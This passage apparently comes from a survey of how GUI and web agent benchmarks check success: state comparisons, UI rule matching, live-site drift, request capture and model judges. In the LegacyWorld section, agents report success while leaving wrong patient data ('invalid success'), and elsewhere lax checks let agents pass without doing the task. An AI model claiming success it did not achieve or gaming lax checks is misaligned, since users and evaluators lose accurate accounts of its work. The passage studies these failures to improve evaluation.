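Each verifier has to pass tests on the real application before it scores anything. The tests cover correct and incorrect results, missing files, and cases where the application is not running. If an endpoint fails, the agent that wrote it corrects the code and tries again.

Wei and colleagues next had a capable agent attempt 450 simple tasks and compared two verdicts on every criterion, one from the verifier and one from a language model that inspected the record of the attempt and the final state. The verdicts disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 tasks. The researchers' procedure attributed 76 of these cases, about one in six of all the tasks, to verifier errors that the earlier tests had not caught.

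One of the errors was in the verifier for darktable, a photo-management program. The agent had to import three images, give them star ratings and attach a tag called "batch_processed". It did everything correctly, but only six of the ten criteria passed. The verifier looked for the tag names in a database called library.db, while the installed version of darktable kept them in data.db. The query failed because the table did not exist, and the verifier treated the failure as a missing tag.

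The agent's reward would have been 0.6 with partial credit and 0 without it. The mistake would have been much easier to notice if the verifier had returned "could not check" instead of "failed".

To repair it, the system froze the final state and changed only the verifier and its documentation. The new code looked up the tag names in data.db and matched them with the image records in library.db. It then passed all ten criteria. With the state frozen, the agent does not have to repeat the task, and any change in the score must come from the verifier.

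The system repaired 68 of the 76 cases, 47 of them in the first round and the rest within three rounds. It recorded each repair as a lesson for later work on the same application. On a separate set of 120 tasks that people had judged, the verifiers' agreement with those people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. A model judge agreed with them less often.

That comparison with human judgments is important because the repair loop searches for disagreements between the verifier and the model, so it cannot find an error they share. It might also "repair" a correct verifier to match a mistaken model. The rise in agreement with people suggests that the loop mostly improved the verifiers, but they still differed from people on about seven of the 120 tasks.

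The quality of a verifier also depends on which properties it tests. In another OpenComputer task, the agent arranges a piano piece for four instruments. The sample checks in the paper count the instruments and require at least 52 notes, which is the correct total. None of them tests the pitches, so an agent could write the entire cello part too high and still pass them all. The task would need other checks to catch that error.

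### What the OpenComputer scores add

The gap between strong and weak agents was much wider on OpenComputer than on OSWorld:

| Agent | Reported OSWorld score | OpenComputer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% |

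Wei and colleagues interpret the large drops among smaller models as a sign that skill on familiar benchmarks does not transfer well. That is plausible, particularly for GUI-OWL, which fell by almost 47 points, but part of the difference could come from tasks with more requirements. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of seven requirements would complete 70% of such tasks, while an agent with an 85% chance would complete only 32%. Real requirements are not independent, but a modest difference in reliability can still produce a large difference in completed tasks.

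### Comparing the state before and after

A verifier can catch side effects, such as a text sent to the wrong person, by comparing the state before and after the run, as *MobileGym* does. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 28 Windows workflows, many of them in old business software that has no convenient interface for other programs.

Their benchmark covers business administration in Adempiere, reports in Crystal, patient records in Open Clinic and OpenMRS, and dental-practice work in DSWin. The remaining tasks use Chrome, VS Code, the image viewer IrfanView, Notepad, Calculator and Windows itself. Domain experts or operational staff confirmed that 18 of the 28 workflows represented real work. Several of the programs are closed source, but they run on a machine the researchers control.

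DSWin is a good test of the method because it stores patient records in local database files. When an agent adds a patient or changes a phone number, the verifier compares the database before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. In one attempt, the agent reported success and returned a plausible patient record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

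Reintjes and colleagues call this an invalid success. They also separate failures that leave the monitored data intact from failures that damage it, since staff can repeat the task after the first kind but have to find and correct the damage after the second. With expert-written instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 28 workflows correctly and left an invalid result in 3. Kimi K2.5 completed 12 correctly and left an invalid result in 10. A success rate alone would show that Kimi completed fewer workflows, but not how often it left an invalid result.

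GPT-5.4 left no invalid results but completed only one workflow, although it had the highest score on OpenComputer. Differences in the tasks, or in the software that passed screenshots and actions between the model and the computer, could explain part of this contrast. Each agent also attempted each task only once with each set of instructions. These runs therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 cannot operate Windows programs.

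A snapshot comparison can detect changes only in the state it covers. A database comparison is the main validator for four of the DSWin tasks, but in Open Clinic, the check for adding an operation report relies mainly on the slot number that the agent returns. Comparing more data increases the risk of false fails, because programs routinely update logs, timestamps and lists of recent files. The task designer has to allow for those changes without excusing harmful ones.

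### How coded checks go wrong

A scripted check returns the same result every time it reads the same state, but that result can be consistently wrong. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks in a recent version of OSWorld, a rate it considers typical of AI benchmarks. One reviewer inspected every task, and another checked a random sample.

The car-rental check from the previous section was too strict and the zoom check was too lax, but a check can also be wrong because its answer key is wrong. In one task, the agent must replace missing values with the average and then find the median price. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that did the work correctly would fail.

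Other tasks have faulty prompts. In one, a user complains that Chrome always opens an unwanted website and asks, "What should I do?" An agent that gives helpful instructions has answered the question, but the task requires it to change the settings. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI could not identify.

Some task instructions have more than one reasonable reading. In one task, the agent has to align the first text box on several slides, which could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them. On two slides, the boxes also belong to groups, so it is unclear which one counts as the first. The two Epoch AI reviewers disagreed about whether this ambiguity made the task unfair. The check accepts only one interpretation, so an agent that chooses another gets no credit even if it operates the software correctly.

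Unlike random noise, these errors don't average out over repeated runs. A wrong answer key fails every agent that finds the right answer, so if 10% of the tasks had one, a perfect agent could score no more than 90%. Lax checks raise scores, because an agent can pass them without doing what the user asked. Someone who inspects the code can find and fix both kinds of error, as OSWorld's maintainers have done in later revisions.

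### Results that state does not capture

Some requirements are hard to check from stored data. Wei and colleagues cite the example of an arrow in Draw.io, a diagram editor. A file check can confirm that the arrow and two boxes exist, but may not confirm that the arrow visibly connects the boxes as intended. Code can calculate some distances and overlaps, but a person would usually judge the connection by looking at the diagram.

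In other tasks, the application has not stored the result yet. The agent in one *AndroidWorld* task must fill in a new contact's name and phone number without saving, so a database query would find no row for the contact. The tasks of running a stopwatch and entering a timer without starting it pose a similar problem. Rawles and colleagues score all three by reading the elements on the screen.

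## Matching patterns in the interface during execution

When a verifier can't read an application's data, it can use execution-pattern matching to score an attempt from what appeared on the screen. The benchmark's control program records each step, usually as a screenshot, the UI tree and the agent's action, and the verifier applies hand-written rules to that record.

### One rule and three attempts

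One *MobileBench-OL* task is to change a user's profile picture on Bilibili, a Chinese video app, to a random one. The profile belongs to an online account, so the verifier can't look up the result. Wu and colleagues instead wrote two conditions in a form of XPath, a language for finding elements in a tree. In simplified form, they are:

```
1. //*[(@text="Avatar" or @text="Change Avatar")
       and tapped(@bounds)]
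2. //*[contains(@package, "bili") and @text="Shuffle"
       and tapped(@bounds)]
```

The expression `//*` matches any element on the screen, `@text` is the element's text, and `@package` identifies the app. `tapped(@bounds)` is my shorthand for a test of whether the agent's tap landed inside the element's rectangle. Each condition must hold at some step, and the agent must finish by declaring the task complete.

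Suppose three agents attempt the task:

- **Correct pass:** The first agent wanders through the settings menu, finds the profile page, and taps "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle". A new picture appears. The rule ignores the detour and passes the attempt.
- **False pass:** The second agent taps the same two buttons, but the connection drops and the server never saves the new picture. Both taps are in the record, so the attempt passes.
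- **False fail:** The third agent opens the phone's photo gallery and picks a picture at random. The user has a random new picture, but the agent never tapped "Shuffle", so the attempt fails.

A third condition could require a confirmation message, which would catch the dropped connection. But if the app sometimes saves the picture without showing that message, the stricter rule would mark some successful attempts as failures.

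In Bilibili, a user can open "My Favorites" by tapping either the words or the star beside them. A rule that used only the rectangle around the words would fail an agent that tapped the star, so Wu and colleagues used the larger element that contains both.

Writing such rules takes a lot of work. Annotators first carried out each task on a phone, and experts wrote its conditions. Annotators and UI-TARS-1.5, an open-source GUI agent, then produced more attempts, and the experts corrected any rule whose verdict they disagreed with. Each of the 1,080 tasks had at least five attempts, for a total of at least 5,400. The team paid its labelers at least $0.50 per step, so labeling one attempt at a 22-step task would cost at least $11.

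### Screens, milestones and events

*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu et al., 2024) divides a task into sub-goals and looks for each one in the UI tree. In one task, the agent records an income of 8,000 yuan in a finance app and marks it "salary". The sub-goals are the type of entry, the amount and the note. The verifier keeps track of which sub-goals it has matched, because the last page may not show all the details. An agent that enters the right amount and then overwrites it could therefore keep the credit, unless the rule checks again later.

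All nine AndroidLab apps work offline and without an account, so a verifier could probably have read much of their data directly. Xu and colleagues chose interface rules because they did not want to limit the benchmark to tasks that change the device's state. Sorting a band's songs by length, for example, may change only what the music player displays. People had to identify the page information that shows each sub-goal has been met. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the resulting verdicts agree with human ones.

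Some actions barely change the screen. After a user saves a note, for example, an app may briefly show a message and stay on the same page. *MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines the UI tree with click events from Android's accessibility service. If the task is to create a calendar entry called "Laundry", the title box must contain that word, and then the verifier must receive a click event from the save button.

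A click event is better evidence than the coordinates of a tap because it shows which element responded. Developers can make a button respond to taps slightly outside its visible border, so a rule that compares coordinates with the border, such as the Bilibili rule, may miss a tap that worked.

MobileAgentBench has 100 tasks across ten open-source apps, and a short Python file defines the success conditions for each task. The paper does not compare the verdicts from these checks with human judgments. Its "false positive" and "false negative" rates measure how often agents stop too late or too early, not how often the checks are wrong.

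Matching actions without checking the screen is riskier. AndroidArena, an earlier benchmark, accepts an attempt if the required actions appear in the right order, even with other actions in between. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent needs to tap "next" twice to get from page 1 to page 3. If it taps "next", "previous" and "next", the record contains both required taps, but the agent is on page 2.

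Benchmarks also differ on whether an agent has to declare a task complete to pass. MobileAgentBench passes an attempt once the success conditions appear, even if the agent carries on. MobileBench-OL fails an attempt that meets every condition if the agent runs out of steps before declaring the task complete.

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to 57 apps, including commercial ones such as Expedia, Instagram and Walmart. For each of 496 tasks, people marked the "essential states" that any successful attempt should reach. If the task is to empty a Best Buy shopping cart, one essential state is a text box that reads "Your cart is empty". A second text box confirms that the agent is on the cart page. An agent could pass this check without removing anything if the cart was empty at the start, so the check still depends on proper setup.

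Commercial pages vary between visits, so LlamaTouch matches them in two stages. It first looks for a recorded screen with the same function as the annotated one, using Android's internal name for the screen and, where that is not specific enough, text similarity. It then compares the marked elements, most of which must match exactly. An attempt passes if it reaches all the essential states in order. For 441 of the 496 tasks, those states are all on one screen, so the check usually covers little of the agent's route.

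Six annotators, all members of the research team, recorded the tasks and marked the states. At least three of them settled any doubtful case. Still, an annotator may overlook another way to succeed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to delete YouTube, and the annotator might mark a tap on "Uninstall" as essential. If YouTube was never on the phone, the agent has nothing to uninstall but would still fail under that rule.

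### How well the rules agree with people

Two of these papers, LlamaTouch and MobileBench-OL, checked their verdicts against human judgments. The LlamaTouch counts below are calculated from its published percentages for four agents, while the MobileBench-OL counts cover only UI-TARS-1.5.

| | LlamaTouch | MobileBench-OL |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,974 | 1,080 |
| Successes according to people | 121 | 556 |
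| Successes the rules missed (false fails) | 25 | 22 |
| Failures the rules passed (false passes) | 75 | 5 |
| Overall agreement | 94.9% | 97.5% |

The agreement rates are similar, but LlamaTouch's is much less impressive because its agents rarely succeeded. A verifier that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with people 93.9% of the time. LlamaTouch's rules passed 171 attempts, of which people judged 75 (44%) to be failures, and missed about one in five of the real successes.

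These errors raised the agents' average success rate from 6.1% to 8.7%. The weakest agent, Auto-UI, went from 1.8% to 4.4%. The four agents kept the same ranking, so the scores were still somewhat useful for comparing them. They would have made a poor training signal, because an agent would have been rewarded for nearly as many failures as successes.

In MobileBench-OL, fewer than 1% of the passes were false, and the rules missed 4% of the successes. The success rate was 49.9% by the rules and 51.5% by human judgment. One likely reason for the better result is that experts tested the rules on several attempts per task and then revised them. The tasks and agents also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that extra work.

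The 97.5% figure may also be somewhat too high. UI-TARS-1.5 produced some of the attempts that Wu and colleagues used to refine the rules, and it was the only agent in the human check. Another agent might take a valid route that the sampled attempts didn't include.

### When the last screen cannot settle the task

*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. The final screen shows a mouse ready for purchase whether the agent compared prices or took the first one it saw. The useful evidence appears earlier in the attempt, for instance when the agent sorts the results by price.

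ProBench has more than 200 tasks in 34 Chinese and English apps. Yang and colleagues collect a description of each tap automatically instead of writing a rule for every task. A program finds the smallest clickable element around the tap and records its text or description. If the element has neither, the program uses its internal name, such as "filter_icon", and any text inside it. A second version has an AI model describe the tap by comparing the screenshots before and after it.

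Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether the agent succeeded, using the list of steps and the last screenshot. In ProBench, therefore, a program can gather the evidence from the interface, but a model gives the verdict. A3, another phone benchmark, relies more on models because one also chooses the essential states.

People found 89.7% of the verdicts correct when the descriptions came from the UI tree and 94.1% when they came from screenshots. For tasks that could be judged from the last screen alone, the figure was 96.0%. Yang and colleagues note that UI tree data can be noisy or missing, which would explain why screenshots did better, but their main results still use the UI tree. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, was also the top-scoring agent in those results, at 40.1%, so it was scoring its own attempts.

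This approach removes the need to write rules, but people still wrote the first tasks, edited the tasks a model generated from them, and cleared each app's history before every run.

Even when an evaluator knows an agent's steps, it still has to judge them. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest mouse, and a rule requires a tap on the sort button. The rule would fail an agent that found the mouse by reading every price in a short, unsorted list. Unless it also checked the product, it would pass an agent that sorted by price and chose a mouse pad because accessories came first.

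### What the label covers

The term "execution-pattern matching" comes from *ScaleWoB* (Liu et al.), which applies it to AndroidLab, OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena. The paper is right that all three benchmarks took a lot of manual work, but the term fits some of their checks much better than others.

In AndroidLab, 93 of the 138 tasks require the agent to carry out an action. The benchmark checks most of these by matching patterns in the interface during execution, and a few by using the device's state. In the other 45 tasks, the agent answers a question, and a language model compares its answer with a stored one.

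OSWorld's verifiers usually read files or settings after the agent stops, so most of its tasks don't involve matching the interface during execution. For some web tasks, the verifiers match elements of the page the agent leaves open, but only at the end.

Windows Agent Arena, a 2024 benchmark from Microsoft, adapted OSWorld's framework to Windows. Like OSWorld's, its scripts inspect the machine after the attempt. A script that looks for something in the interface counts as interface pattern matching, but one that opens a file does not.

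MobileBench-OL, MobileAgentBench and LlamaTouch are clearer examples of interface matching than two of the three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues name. Even LlamaTouch has ten checks that query the phone to find out whether an app is installed, so the label describes individual checks more accurately than whole benchmarks.

### Changes that break a rule

One OSWorld task asks the agent to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. According to Epoch AI, the verifier finds the relevant parts of the page with absolute XPaths. An absolute XPath gives the full route from the top of the page to an element, as in this invented example:

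```
/html/body/div[2]/main/div[3]/span
```

Here, `div[3]` means the third block inside the main part of the page. If TripAdvisor adds a banner above it, the hotel information may move to the fourth block. The path then leads to the wrong element or to nothing, so an agent fails even if it did the search correctly. Epoch AI warns that a change to the site's structure would make the task unsolvable.

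The Bilibili rule is less fragile because it searches the whole screen for a label. It would still work if the "Shuffle" button moved, but not if an app update renamed the button "Random".

Wu and colleagues tested agents on the latest versions of the benchmark's apps two months after building it, and scores changed by up to 5%. Some of that change could come from rules that no longer matched, and some from screens that had become easier or harder to use. The team recommends using the original app versions to reproduce its results, although an old version can still display new content from the app company's servers.

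Pop-ups could also cause errors, because an advertisement that covers the page when the control program saves the UI tree may hide the text that the rule needs. Wu and colleagues repeated 310 tasks with simulated disruptions, including pop-ups, slow pages and taps that had no effect. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 42% of the tasks with pop-ups and about 60% with each of the other kinds of disruption. Yet the rules' verdicts matched human judgments on 98.7% of these attempts, up from 95.2% for the same tasks without disruptions. The pop-ups were mainly a problem for the agent, though real advertisements might behave differently from the simulated ones.

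Sometimes the verifier can't get a UI tree. Wang and colleagues found that their tool fails on screens with constant animation or video, because the tool waits for the app to become idle. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with the moving playback bars in audio players, and wrote a replacement for their annotation tool. Zhang and colleagues report that some apps built around an embedded web page do not expose their UI trees. A verifier for those apps would have to work from screenshots.

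### What makes the method worth using

Once people have written the rules, scoring takes little compute because the verifier checks them against text and positions in a saved record, usually without calling an AI model. As with a state check, the same record always gets the same verdict. Researchers can trace a scoring error to a particular condition, fix that condition and rescore old attempts if the record contains the necessary evidence.

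The method also works on real apps whose data researchers can't access. It agreed with people 97.5% of the time in MobileBench-OL, compared with 87.37% for the model judge in *AndroidDaily*, although the tasks and agents were different. A carefully tested rule is a good choice when a task has a clear and stable sign of success on the screen, such as a switch that turns on.

The main drawback is the human work, which grows with the number of tasks. *MobiFlow* (2026) reduces this work by combining several recordings of a task into a map of screens and the actions that connect them. It merges equivalent screens from different recordings, so an agent can start on one recorded route and finish on another. For a task that involves posting a comment on the social network Weibo, seven recordings covered all the valid routes the researchers identified. Making the map took less than ten minutes, including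 manual checks.

The benchmark has 240 tasks in 20 widely used apps. Agents move through the map instead of the live app, so app updates can't break the test and agents can't post real comments on Weibo. The paper reports closer agreement with human assessments than *AndroidWorld* achieves, but the two benchmarks use different apps and tasks. The map contains only recorded routes. If an agent takes an action that would work in the live app but wasn't recorded, the screen may stay the same or go blank.

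## Testing on live and proprietary services

Some benchmarks test agents on live services, even though those services will change. Only about 10% of OSWorld's tasks do this, but keeping its scores meaningful has still taken a lot of work.

### What went wrong in OSWorld

XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their first release, according to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. About ten people worked for roughly two months to fix them, and the lab released the result in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified.

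Changes to websites, or their defenses against bots, caused some of the problems:

- Speedtest.net, which measures internet speed, removed the export feature that one task needed.
- The car-rental site Budget.com started showing captchas.
- Steam and NBA.com refused connections from some addresses or regions.
- Some reservation tasks asked for places or dates that were no longer available.

The team replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with a similar one, Ticketek, and extended booking periods from four months to at least eight. Some verifiers now check a page's web address instead of its structure, because the structure tends to change more often. The team also added a label for tasks likely to break again. The TripAdvisor rule from the previous section was still fragile when Epoch AI reviewed a later version.

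Many of the 300 problems were unrelated to websites. For example, one task required the agent to join two data files but didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row, so the verifier had to accept several results. The total therefore overstates how many problems live services caused.

### Why scores from different months are hard to compare

Repairs make a benchmark more accurate, but scores from before and after them aren't directly comparable. Suppose 30 of OSWorld's 361 usual tasks are broken, and an agent can complete 60% of tasks that work properly. It passes about 199 tasks and scores 55%. After the repairs, the same agent scores 60%, which could be mistaken for a five-point improvement in the agent.

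Epoch AI warns about this kind of spurious progress. It found that the July 2025 release had changed most of the task instructions, and that about 10% changed again afterward. By contrast, XLANG Lab says it mainly changed verifiers and edited instructions only when necessary. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but either kind of change can affect scores. Researchers often call every version "OSWorld", so the name alone doesn't identify which tasks an agent attempted.

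Large gains are still informative. The best system in the July 2025 results completed 60.76% of the tasks, while *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper on the benchmark's successor, reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the earlier benchmark. The later instruction changes that Epoch AI counted could explain at most about 10 points of that 23-point gain. But a two-point difference between agents tested six months apart could easily come from changes to the benchmark.

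The computer running the test can also affect the result, since slow loading can disrupt a task's setup. XLANG Lab now offers to run agents on its own cloud platform, so that they all get the same tasks and similar machines. Two agents tested there in different months may still get different versions of a website.

The eight Google Drive tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* can fail during setup because of a changed network address, a limit on Google's API or a regional restriction, according to the project page. The maintainers accept scores with or without these tasks and ask researchers to report which set they used.

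If developers leave out the benchmark's eight tasks on a commercial service, an agent that passes 250 of the other 361 tasks scores 69.3%. On the full set of 369, the same agent would score 67.8% if it failed all eight and 69.9% if it passed them all. Leaving them out changes the score only slightly, but the agent is then not tested on that service.

### How quickly live-web tasks expire

Other benchmarks consist entirely of tasks on live websites. Some of the best evidence on how long such tasks last comes from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks recorded on 137 sites. *WebCanvas* (2024) and *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) both rechecked samples of it. The second paper introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, whose dataset page lists every task its maintainers have changed. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training web agents,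 provides similar evidence for WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 sites.

| Tasks | Source | Number checked | Problems or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web sample | *WebCanvas* | 780 | 96 expired (12%) |
| Mind2Web sample | Xue and colleagues | 650 | 47% invalid or with an outdated recorded route |
| WebVoyager | *Back to Basics* | 643 | 107 impossible, outdated or blocked (17%) |
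| Online-Mind2Web, April 2025 to January 2026 | *Online-Mind2Web* | 300 | 49 changed (16%) |

These figures measure different things. The 47% includes tasks an agent might still complete by a new route. *WebCanvas* excluded tasks with specific dates or times, which are especially likely to expire. The Online-Mind2Web figure counts only the tasks the maintainers changed, so it leaves out any that expired unnoticed.

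Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web by keeping 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewriting 24, taking 34 from the *WebCanvas* set and writing 75 new ones. They left out sites with strong bot protection. Even so, the maintainers replaced 36 tasks that no longer worked or had run into captchas in November 2025, and ten more by early January. Three of the 36 had already needed an update in April.

When the maintainers replace a task, they try to keep the same website and a similar number of steps. They add the date to the new task's ID so researchers can tell the versions apart. An agent tested before the April update and one tested in January 2026 would have only 251 unchanged tasks in common, so a fair comparison would use only those. This is possible for agents on the official leaderboard because its maintainers, the NLP Group at Ohio State University, publish a verdict for each task.

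The maintainers also plan to revise the simple tasks once agents do very well on the benchmark. The revision would keep the benchmark useful for distinguishing between agents, but it would lower scores for a reason unrelated to changing websites.

WebVoyager has not been actively maintained, so other teams have made their own corrections. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the developers of the agent Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, made many tasks easier. For example, one task required a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and Skyvern's version accepted 4.5 stars.

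Removing problem tasks can change a score a lot. In *Back to Basics*, the same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after the researchers removed the problem tasks. The shorter list may be a fairer test, but the 69.2% is not comparable with another team's score on the full set.

*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends recalculating earlier scores whenever a task is removed, which requires only the old task-by-task results. If the maintainers replace a task instead, someone has to run the old agents again, and companies may have withdrawn the models those agents used.

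Researchers can also write tasks that depend less on particular sites. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) mostly sets broad research questions that agents can answer from various sources. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that its verifiers depend on, and archives every version of the benchmark. Letting agents choose their sources works well for finding information, but a task such as returning a jacket has to be done on the site that sold it.

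### Using a vendor's test instance

Some software companies host test copies of their products for outside developers. These copies run the real product, but their data is separate from any customer's. If a copy has an API for reading records, a verifier can check those records without a screenshot or a rebuilt application.

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with ServiceNow, a commercial platform for handling workplace requests such as ordering a laptop or reporting a computer fault. The benchmark has 33 tasks (Rawles and colleagues earlier counted 29), and filling in different values produces 19,912 versions of them.

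In a typical task, the agent receives a list of values and has to fill in a form with up to 26 fields. After the agent submits the form, the verifier queries the database for the new record and compares its values with those in the list. A cleanup function then removes what the task left behind.

Only 14 of the 33 tasks, those with forms or product orders, get their reward from a database query. Another 12 involve sorting or filtering a list, which may leave the stored records unchanged, so the verifier checks the list in the browser. For the other seven, the verifier checks the agent's answer, the page the agent reached or the user account it logged in to.

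Each task also has a hand-written script that completes it automatically. If a ServiceNow update breaks the script, the maintainers know that the task may need repair. This is an easy way to detect drift, and similar scripts could have exposed some of OSWorld's website problems earlier. However, a script can also break when a button moves, even if an agent could still do the task.

Resetting a hosted product is harder than resetting a virtual machine. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a sequel to *WorkArena* with 682 longer tasks, added an installer that gives every test instance the same settings and layouts. Each task runs in a new user account, which the system deletes afterward, so if one agent hides a column in a list, the next agent still sees the original layout.

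Researchers who test agents on a proprietary service depend on its vendor for access. ServiceNow's developer program offers free instances, but according to the University of North Carolina guide *Creating Your Own Personal ServiceNow Test Instance* (2020), the company took back any instance that went unused for ten days, and its data was lost. ServiceNow now also provides instances for the WorkArena benchmark. Researchers must apply to use them, and the company monitors their activity and may wipe or withdraw an instance without notice.

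ServiceNow also prohibits training on these instances. The database checks could supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but developers would have to run them elsewhere.

*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with Salesforce, which companies use to manage sales and customer service. Anyone can sign up for a free developer account, which has the same interface as the paid product. The benchmark's 300 tasks are based on interviews with people who use Salesforce at work.

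In one task, the agent adds a field that counts the days until a sale closes and makes it visible only to marketing users. The verifiers inspect the resulting data and settings through Salesforce's APIs and give partial credit for milestones. Using a browser tool, GPT-5 completed 51% of the tasks and had an average milestone score of 0.73.

Fully resetting Salesforce would require a new account for every attempt, which Dai and colleagues considered impractical. Instead, they download the configuration files before testing and restore the ones the agent changed. This method relies on knowing which settings each task should affect, so an unexpected change elsewhere might persist and affect a later task.

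Both benchmarks come from the vendors' own research departments, although outside developers can use the same interfaces as the verifiers. The tasks can only involve features included in the free accounts, and the data doesn't come from real customers. Many consumer services offer no comparable test copy, and the travel company in the earlier hotel example may have little reason to provide one.

### Stopping the final request

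Researchers who don't have a test copy of a site can let an agent use the real one and block the last step. Pressing "Place order" makes the browser send the site's server a request containing details such as the items and the delivery address. A program that monitors the browser can save this request and block it before it leaves the computer.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) used this method for 153 tasks on 144 live sites. A person first completed each task and identified the request that would make the change permanent. In one task, the agent creates a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible meeting times. When the agent submits the poll, the program captures the request containing the four times before it reaches Doodle.

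The site's owner doesn't have to provide an account or open the site's database, but the site can still block the agent. Each attempt starts with a fresh browser profile, and blocking the final request leaves no order or poll to undo. But earlier steps still reach the server. An agent that succeeded on the Doodle task created an account along the way, and a new browser profile wouldn't delete it.

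The method worked on all 153 human demonstrations and didn't block any ordinary page navigation. An agent might still take a route that sends a different request. To look for such cases, Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 other requests that could have changed data on a server. They manually inspected the 464 that contained words such as "submit" or "payment" and found none that completed an irreversible task.

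Some tasks are unsuitable because blocking one request wouldn't make them safe. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or payments they could not safely intercept. They also left out sites that required a government ID or a code sent by phone. Because the server never replies to the blocked request, the method can't test what an agent does when a card is declined or the last room has just sold out.

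The captured request is strong evidence of what the agent tried to submit, but a rule that checks only for that request can give a false pass. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the checkout page sent a request that matched the rule while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still typing the address. Several required fields were empty, and the agent never submitted the form. A stricter rule could have required a complete address, but each site would need its own rules for cases like this.

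Zhang and colleagues therefore use a model judge to decide whether an attempt passes by comparing it with the human demonstration. The judge can pass an attempt without a captured request if the agent completed every earlier step and was then blocked at a point the task allows. According to the published success rates, the eight agents passed 215 of 1,224 attempts, but the program captured a final request in only 111. At least 104 passes, or 48%, therefore had no captured request.

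The judge's verdicts are a weak substitute for human review in some of these results. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 attempts and human reviewers passed 53, and they agreed on 47 of those successes. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 and the reviewers passed 13. The reported agreement rate of 84.97% for GPT-5.4 means they disagreed on 23 of the 153 attempts. Since 23 is the sum of the judge's 10 passes and the reviewers' 13, they did not agree on a single success.

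Request capture is therefore a good way to prevent harm and collect evidence, but *ClawBench* doesn't yet show that it provides a reliable reward. As a reward, it would be most convincing for tasks where success requires sending a request and code can check every important field.

### The case for accepting drift

Xue and colleagues argue that tests should resemble how people use agents, with realistic tasks on many real websites. On these sites, products go out of stock, pages load slowly and pop-ups cover buttons. An agent that can't handle these problems will also fail when people use it. Removing them from a benchmark may make its scores easier to reproduce but less useful for deciding whether to rely on the agent.

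The argument is convincing for changes that an agent could handle. If a shop has sold out of the requested shoes, a good agent can report this or suggest another pair. But when speedtest.net removed its export feature, no agent could complete the original task, and the most useful response was to tell the user. A verifier that still checked for the exported file would mark that response as a failure.

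Bot checks are harder to classify. They caused 8 of the 26 Claude Sonnet 4.6 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined. People who use an agent may meet the same checks, so these failures are partly realistic. But a benchmark can also provoke checks by visiting a site more often than one person's assistant usually would. *Back to Basics* reports that checks became more frequent as the researchers sent more requests from one network address, so they waited two minutes between attempts on the same site.

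Drift is less of a problem when researchers want to know which agent is best today. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on training web agents, moved expired travel dates into the future and tested every model during the same period. The agents may still see different stock or advertisements, but the websites are broadly similar.

Measuring progress over several years is harder. Researchers could rerun an old agent whenever they test a new one. If the old agent's score falls from 50% to 45%, the benchmark has probably become harder, and they can take that into account.

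XLANG Lab has moved away from live sites. Its *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long tasks and uses 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, which avoids redesigns and bot checks. The benchmark can still change a task while the agent is working, for example by sending an email with new information. Every agent can then get the same change and the verifier can account for it, but the researchers have to think of each change in advance.

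## Using AI models as judges

A model judge works from the same screens as the agent, so it can score attempts even when researchers can't read the app's data. A passive judge reviews only a finished recording of screenshots and actions, while active verification lets the judge return to the software for more evidence.

Benchmarks of commercial apps often depend on passive judging. A3, for example, covers 20 mainstream apps from Google Play, and *MobileGym* describes A3's use of a model judge as giving up determinism to gain coverage. *AndroidDaily* is the best source on how such a judge works because it reports detailed counts of the judge's mistakes.

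### From a recording to a verdict

Many *AndroidDaily* instructions are vague. In one, the user wants help finding a place to take the kids at the weekend. Sui and colleagues therefore pair each task with a written guideline in three tiers. For the weekend outing, it might look like this:

- **Operational obligations:** The agent must search for family activities near the user and open the page for at least one of them.
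- **Output quality:** The answer must name a specific place that suits children and is open at the weekend.
- **Negative constraints:** The agent must not buy tickets or contact the venue.

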